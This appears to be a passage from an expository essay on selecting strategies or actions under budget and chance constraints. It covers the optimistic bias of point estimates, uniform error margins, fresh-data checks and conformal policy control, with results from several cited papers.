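In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Minkyoung Kim and Beakcheol Jang compare rules for a planner who must choose a strategy, such as a way of treating patients, from a list to get the best outcome within a budget $B$. The cost $C(g)$ of a strategy $g$ varies between patients because those who stay ill longer receive more treatment. The planner has to estimate this cost from the records of patients whose treatment often differed from $g$. The amount by which the cost stays below the budget serves as the margin.

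The point-estimate rule takes the strategy with the best estimated outcome among those whose estimated average cost $\hat C(g)$ is within the budget. If $g^*$ is the strategy it picks, Kim and Jang state the bias as

$$E[\hat C(g^*) - C(g^*)] < 0 .$$

The planner therefore underestimates the cost of its choice on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This bias depends on the strategies having separate errors. When Gary drove at his best estimate of a single unmarked speed limit, his error averaged zero, but he still broke the limit half the time. Lam and Qian (2019) likewise point out in *Validating Optimization with Uncertain Constraints* that if the best permitted solution to an optimization problem lies exactly on the limit, a point estimate will lead to a violation about half the time.

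The margin rule holds part of the budget back and requires

$$\hat C(g) + \kappa\,\hat\sigma_C(g) \le B ,$$

where $\hat\sigma_C(g)$ is the estimated standard deviation of the cost. The planner has to choose $\kappa$, and Kim and Jang note that even a choice between 0.25 and 0.5 would require comparing the results with the true optimum, which nobody knows in practice.

Their preferred rule is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of going over budget to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

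$$\Pr(C(g) > B) \le \varepsilon .$$

In a simulation of sepsis treatment with a budget of 12 treatments, 12 of the 21 strategies stayed within the budget on average. But five of those 12 exceeded it more than 20% of the time, and a chance constraint with a 20% tolerance ruled out exactly those five.

A chance constraint counts a small overrun the same as a huge one. If the harm grows with the size of the overrun, as it might with a cumulative dose of a drug, the planner can instead require the worst 20% of costs to average no more than the budget. Under this much stricter requirement, the planner's strategies in four test settings went over budget only 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 6% to 12% under the chance constraint.

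### How often each rule went over budget

Kim and Jang tested the rules in five settings. Two are medical simulators, one for sepsis and one for tumor growth. A third combines records of 3,000 real intensive-care patients with simulated outcomes, and a fourth combines real data on jet-engine wear with simulated overhauls. In these four, they could calculate the true cost and outcome of every strategy. They added random errors of 15% to these figures and recorded which strategy each rule selected, with a tolerance of 20% for the chance constraint.

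| Setting | Violations: point estimate | Violations: margin | Violations: chance constraint | Outcome lost: point estimate | Outcome lost: margin | Outcome lost: chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | 19.9 | 16.9 |
| Tumor growth | 15.2% | 0% | 0.02% | 0.5 | 18.4 | 11.1 |
| Intensive care | 7.3% | 0% | 0% | 3.5 | 17.2 | 14.9 |
| Engine maintenance | 5.3% | 0% | 0.21% | 0.4 | 12.3 | 9.5 |

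A violation here means the chosen strategy's true average cost was over budget. The outcome lost is measured in percentage points of survival or success, relative to the best strategy whose true average cost was within budget.

The zeros partly reflect this way of counting. A rule that holds back part of the budget will rarely pick a strategy whose average cost exceeds the full budget, and the paper attributes the margin rule's zeros to that rule's admission test. A more informative measure is how often the chosen strategy goes over budget. In the sepsis simulation with a budget of 12, this happened 43% of the time under the point-estimate rule and 13% under the chance constraint.

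The fifth setting is a trial of Drink Less, an app that helps people cut down on alcohol. The planner chose how often to send notifications to 349 participants, within a budget of 15 each. Nobody knows the true effect of the policies that the trial didn't use, so the figures are estimates. The point-estimate rule's choices went over budget about 15% of the time, compared with 12% for the chance constraint and 10% for the margin rule. The chance constraint lowered expected uses of the app only slightly, from 2.66 to 2.63, whereas the margin rule lowered them to 2.28.

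The sepsis simulation also tested the two kinds of error separately. Adding errors to the costs alone raised the point-estimate rule's violations from 12.8% to 14.0%, while adding errors to the outcomes alone lowered them to 6.3%. More treatment costs more and usually works better, so ranking by outcome leads the planner toward the budget limit. Errors in the ranking weaken this tendency.

Random errors hardly affected the chance constraint, but systematic ones did. The planner had no violations when it underestimated every cost by 10%, but the violation rate was 0.7% at 30% and 33% at 50%. Errors that differed between strategies were more harmful. In the intensive-care setting, one statistical model underestimated costs by only 5% on average, but its errors ranged from −28% for some strategies to +79% for another. With this model, the planner chose an over-budget strategy under the chance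 constraint 12% to 15% of the time. A small average error is therefore not enough to make selection safe, because the planner can select the strategies with the worst individual errors.

### A margin wide enough for every candidate

An estimated chance constraint is still subject to selection. The planner observes only a sample, and a strategy that goes over budget too often may happen to do well in it. In some tests, nearly half of the strategies the rule recommended had a true overrun probability above the tolerance.

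The planner can allow for this by making sure that all its estimates are accurate at once. Suppose it has costs for $n$ independent people under each of $N$ strategies. For any one strategy, a standard result called the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the chance that the observed share of overruns is off by more than $\delta$ to $2e^{-2n\delta^2}$. The chance that at least one of $N$ things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that at least one estimate is off by more than $\delta$ is therefore at most

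$$2N e^{-2n\delta^2} .$$

Setting this equal to a small number $\eta$ and solving for $\delta$ gives

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\eta)}{2n}} .$$

With probability at least $1-\eta$, every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, including the estimate for the chosen strategy, however the planner chose it. When this holds, any strategy that passes the test has a true overrun probability of at most $\varepsilon + \delta$.

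With $\eta$ at 5%, Kim and Jang get a $\delta$ of about 0.10 for the 349 participants and 17 policies in the Drink Less trial. A tolerance of 0.20 then guarantees only that the true probability is below about 0.30. In their tests with known costs, the true probability exceeded such a ceiling in at most 0.4% of recommendations, although the bound allows 5%.

The number of candidates has little effect on $\delta$ because it enters the formula through a logarithm. With 349 people, $\delta$ would be 0.07 for a single policy fixed in advance and 0.16 for a million policies. The sample size matters more, since halving $\delta$ takes four times as many people. To be sure of staying below 20%, the planner would have to require an observed rate of no more than about 10%. The planner could not use this formula to guarantee a rate below 5%, even if nobody in the sample went over budget, because the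 inequality is crude for rare events. If none of the 349 people went over budget under some policy, an exact calculation that still allows for all 17 policies would put that policy's true rate at no more than 1.7%.

The planner must count every strategy it could have chosen, including those it rejected, and must list them before looking at the data. If an agent invents a thousand plans, discards most after seeing how they perform, and counts only the ten that remain, its $N$ is a hundred times too low.

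The same reasoning applies to permissibility margins. A prohibited action can pass only if its error exceeds the required estimated margin. For thirty options with independent, bell-shaped errors, requiring a margin of 2.93 standard deviations, as in the example of thirty speed limits, keeps the chance that any prohibited action passes at or below 5%. For 1,000 options, the required margin is about 3.9 standard deviations. This 5% limit holds for any prior and any relationship between value and wrongness. In the extreme world where value was the negative of the margin, a 5% Bayesian test that ignored value led to a violation in 71% of searches through 1,000 options. The wider margin keeps that rate at or below 5%.

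The guarantee requires knowing how the errors are distributed instead of knowing the prior. A margin of 3.9 standard deviations is enough only if errors that large occur no more than about once in 20,000 judgments. If 1% of the errors came from a distribution with three times the standard deviation, the chance that a prohibited action passed could be as high as 64%.

A margin can also cover too much. Lam and Qian complain that many methods protect every possible decision at once. Suppose a plan's loss is a weighted sum of 100 independent bell-shaped risks and must stay within a limit 95% of the time. The planner chooses the weights before the risks turn out, and the sum also follows a bell curve, so a reserve of 1.64 standard deviations is enough. A method that guards against every combination of risks in a region containing 95% of the possibilities needs a reserve of about 11 standard deviations.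 That larger reserve would make sense if the planner chose the weights after the risks had turned out, much as the company in the emissions example chose its mix of pollutants using estimates that already contained the errors.

### Checking the choice on fresh evidence

Lam and Qian propose splitting the data instead. The planner uses one part to produce a short series of plans, from bold to cautious, by varying a single setting. It then checks these plans on the rest of the data and picks the best one that passes. The safety margin has to cover only the plans in the series, not every plan the planner might have chosen.

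Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* why the check needs new data. If a planner picks a plan because it did well in past situations, those situations are no longer interchangeable with the next one, but the situations in a fresh sample are. By the same ranking argument that Gary used for his 99 earlier countries, with 99 new situations and a limit of 5%, the plan passes if it fails in no more than four of them.

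If a plan fails the check, Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing new data and solving the problem again until a plan passes, which reintroduces selection. A plan with a true failure rate of 10% has about a 2.5% chance of passing one such check. If the planner tries thirty such plans, each with fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is about 54%.

The same thing happens when an agent checks one finalist after another. In the extreme world, an agent with thirty options commits a violation in 98 of 100 searches. Suppose a second judge, equally noisy but independent, checks the chosen action. The agent then commits a violation in about 22 of 100 searches if it does nothing when that action fails, but in about 72 if it keeps moving to the next most valuable action until one passes.

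Even the agent that stops after one failure should not treat a pass as proof that an action is permitted. It acts in only about 23 of the 100 searches, so the check prevents most violations. But nearly all the actions the agent does take are prohibited, because nearly every action it submitted to the check was prohibited.

A planner that wants to check several finalists can use a joint margin. Lam and Qian calculate one from the correlations between the finalists' errors. Plans that fail in the same situations need a margin only slightly larger than a single plan's, while thirty plans with unrelated errors would again need 2.93 standard deviations.

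A fresh check removes the effect of luck in the first estimate, but not a mistake that both judges or both halves of the data share. A company that wants an independent opinion on a plan therefore needs a second lawyer who hasn't seen the first opinion and who reasons differently from the first lawyer.

Checking also doesn't improve the choice. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out that removing the optimistic bias leaves the planner with the same policy, which may be no better than the existing one. They propose choosing a policy with the later check in mind. Much of the past data is irrelevant to a new policy that differs greatly from the existing one, so its benefits are hard to confirm. The policy most likely to pass a significance test stays close to current practice and makes a small improvement.

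Splitting also leaves less data for choosing an action, because the planner can't use the data it reserves for checking, as Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) explain in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*. Cross-validation reduces this loss by repeating the split in different ways, but it either uses smaller samples each time or requires solving the problem once for every observation. They derive a formula that estimates the bias directly. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the plain estimate overstated a portfolio's performance and fivefold cross-validation understated it, while the formula came close to the true value. However, the formula corrects the average bias and doesn't guarantee that a chosen action stays within a limit.

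### Limiting how far behavior changes

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Drew Prinster and colleagues, builds the allowance for selection into the choice itself, so it doesn't need a separate sample to check the result. It extends conformal risk control, a method for choosing among settings that range from cautious to bold. Suppose Gary has records of 99 past trips. For each setting, he counts how many of those trips would have broken a rule, adds one for an imaginary trip that did, and divides by 100. He then uses the boldest setting for which the result is at most 5%. The imaginary trip stands in for the next one, whose outcome he doesn't know. If the next trip is another random draw from the same group, his chance of a violation is at most 5%, averaged over the records he might have had.

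This requires that a bolder setting never turns a violation into a permitted trip. Otherwise the number of violations can fall as well as rise as settings get bolder, and the boldest setting that passes may have passed by luck. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with the most cautious setting, try bolder ones in order, and choose the last one before the first failure. In their simulations, this method stayed within the limits that the standard method exceeded. They also used it to filter doubtful claims out of a language model's medical answers, and the share of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below the chosen level.

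Conformal policy control applies this search to a policy, meaning the probabilities with which an agent takes each action in a given situation. The agent needs a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average violation rate is at most some level $\alpha$, and records of what happened under it. It also has a new policy $\pi_t$ that someone has optimized for reward. It combines the two by limiting the likelihood ratio, which is the new probability of an action divided by the old one:

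$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

Here $a$ is an action, $x$ the situation and $\beta$ the cap. The agent then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For example, Gary might choose among three cars like this:

| Car | Safe policy | Cap of 2 | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| Sports car | 9% | 60% | 30% |
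| Converted racing car | 1% | 7% | 60% |

A cap of 0.1 would give him the safe policy, and a cap of 60 would give him the optimized one. (The rescaling is why the racing car ends up at 7% and not 2%.)

Next, the agent uses its old records to estimate the violation rate under each cap. With a cap of 2, Gary would take the racing car 6.7 times as often as before, so each past trip in it counts 6.7 times, and each past trip in the family car counts 0.37 times. He only needs to know how his own choices will change, because the old trips already show what happens on the roads.

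The agent then raises the cap step by step. At each step it adds an imaginary violation with the largest weight any action could have, and it keeps the last cap before the estimated rate exceeds $\alpha$. If it compared all the caps and took the highest one that looked safe, it would favor caps whose risk it had underestimated. Finally, it draws actions from one of the two original policies and rejects some at random, in the proportions needed to produce the capped policy, so neither policy has to be retrained.

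If $L$ is the loss from an action and $B$ is now the largest possible loss, the guarantee is

$$E[L] \;\le\; \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon .$$

$\epsilon$ measures the fractional change in the chosen cap if one record replaced another. With $\alpha$ at 20% and a loss of 1 for each violation, an average change of 5% gives a limit of 24%. The extra term allows for the remaining effect of selection, since luck has a large effect on a cap that depends heavily on one record. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute over many rounds, so the experiments use approximations.

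One experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of them infeasible, and learned from the results of each round. More than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible without the method, whereas with it the rate followed the tolerance that the researchers set. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no control, because the model wasted fewer trials. But those tolerances are very lax, and an infeasible sequence wastes only a trial. A limit that protects people would have to be far stricter, and caution might not improve the results there.

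Another experiment is closer to the case where value and wrongness go together. A model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, airfoil noise and health care use. Selection favored the records the model was most uncertain about, and the researchers defined the constraint so that those records were often infeasible. Conformal policy control held violations at the 20% target while the model's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than those of an unconstrained model.

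The cap also protects against some of the errors made when a search moves beyond familiar actions. If the safe policy never takes an action, the capped policy never takes it either, and rare actions become common only if the records justify it. But the agent also gives up the chance of finding a good action that nobody has tried.

Like the Bayesian guarantee, this one holds on average, here over situations and past records, and not for each action. A 5% limit would allow a process in which one policy in twenty always broke the rule and the other nineteen never did. Seldonian algorithms, which Prinster and colleagues compare with their own, instead ensure with high probability that the policy they return meets its limit, which usually makes them more cautious.

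The situations must also stay much the same. If Gary moves to a country with icy roads, his old records may no longer show how dangerous each car is, and he will need new records.

Most importantly, a safe policy must exist, and its records must show which actions broke the rule. The paper's answer is that any existing practice will do if its risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for a tolerance of 20%, but demanding for grave wrongs. In Barrington's example, Gary may accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Because the method always adds one imaginary violation, he would need at least 9,999 past trips without a death before he could depart from the safe policy, which here is his existing way of driving.

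### What caution costs

A guarantee that covers more options refuses more permitted actions. Suppose true margins and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and half of all actions are permitted. The table shows what happens if the agent wants at most a 5% chance that any prohibited action passes, without using a prior:

| Number of options | Estimated margin required | Share of permitted actions that pass | Chance that at least one action passes |
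|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 23% | 12% |
| 30 | 2.93 | 4% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.6% | 95% |

A test that required only a positive estimated margin would pass 75% of permitted actions. An agent with the right prior, and values unrelated to the margins, could require an estimated margin of 2.33 for any number of options and pass about 10%. With 1,000 options, an agent without that prior loses most of the permitted actions it could otherwise have used. A wide search partly makes up for this, since about three of the 1,000 options will still pass. An agent with only thirty options will more often than not have to do nothing, which is acceptable only if doing nothing is permitted.

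In Kim and Jang's tests, the chance constraint lost 10 to 17 percentage points, but most of this loss would occur even without uncertainty about the strategies. Without any added errors, the constraint still lost 6 to 14 points, and the errors added only another 1 to 5. The tests compare each rule with the best strategy whose average cost is within the budget, and such a strategy may go over budget nearly half the time. A planner who won't accept overspending that often has to give up some of the outcome even with perfect knowledge.

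In the sepsis simulation with a budget of 12, a tolerance of 2% lowered survival by 46 points, 20% by 27 and 50% by less than 3. But at 50%, the average cost of the chosen strategy was over budget in 19% of recommendations. If the limit is an administrative budget, many planners would accept some overruns to save more patients. An absolutist cannot make that trade, and so must accept the full loss of survival under a strict tolerance.

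More data reduce the loss from caution but can't always remove it. Kim and Jang cite a 2026 result by Sun about policies whose average cost must stay within a budget. No statistical rule can both always stay within the budget and always achieve the best outcome the budget allows. If the best policy uses the whole budget, the loss doesn't vanish as the sample grows.

A similar difficulty arises with chance constraints. Suppose a strategy may go over budget at most 20% of the time, and the best strategy does so exactly 20% of the time in one possible world and 20.1% in another. In a sample of 349 people, the observed rate typically varies by about two percentage points, so the planner can't tell the two worlds apart. A test that nearly always rejects the strategy in the second world will also nearly always reject it in the first, where it is permitted. Telling the worlds apart reliably would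 take well over a million people, and more if the true rate were even closer to the limit.

Kim and Jang therefore prove a weaker guarantee, that their rule does nearly as well as the best strategy that would pass at a tolerance stricter by $\delta$. This is of little use to a planner who has 349 people and 17 policies and must stay below 20%. The planner has to set its tolerance at about 10%, and the guarantee then compares its choice only with policies that almost never go over budget.
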